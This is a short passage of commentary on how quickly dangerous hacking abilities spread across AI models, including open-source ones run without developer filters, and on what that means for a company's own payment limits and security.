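The disagreement depends partly on how quickly dangerous abilities spread. If only a few companies have models that can break into well-protected systems, controls on those companies can prevent much of the harm. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have similar abilities soon. Anyone could then run such a model without its developer's filters or monitoring, and potential victims would depend more on their own security. For the invoice company, that means keeping its payment limits and fixing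 known flaws in its own systems, whichever model it buys.
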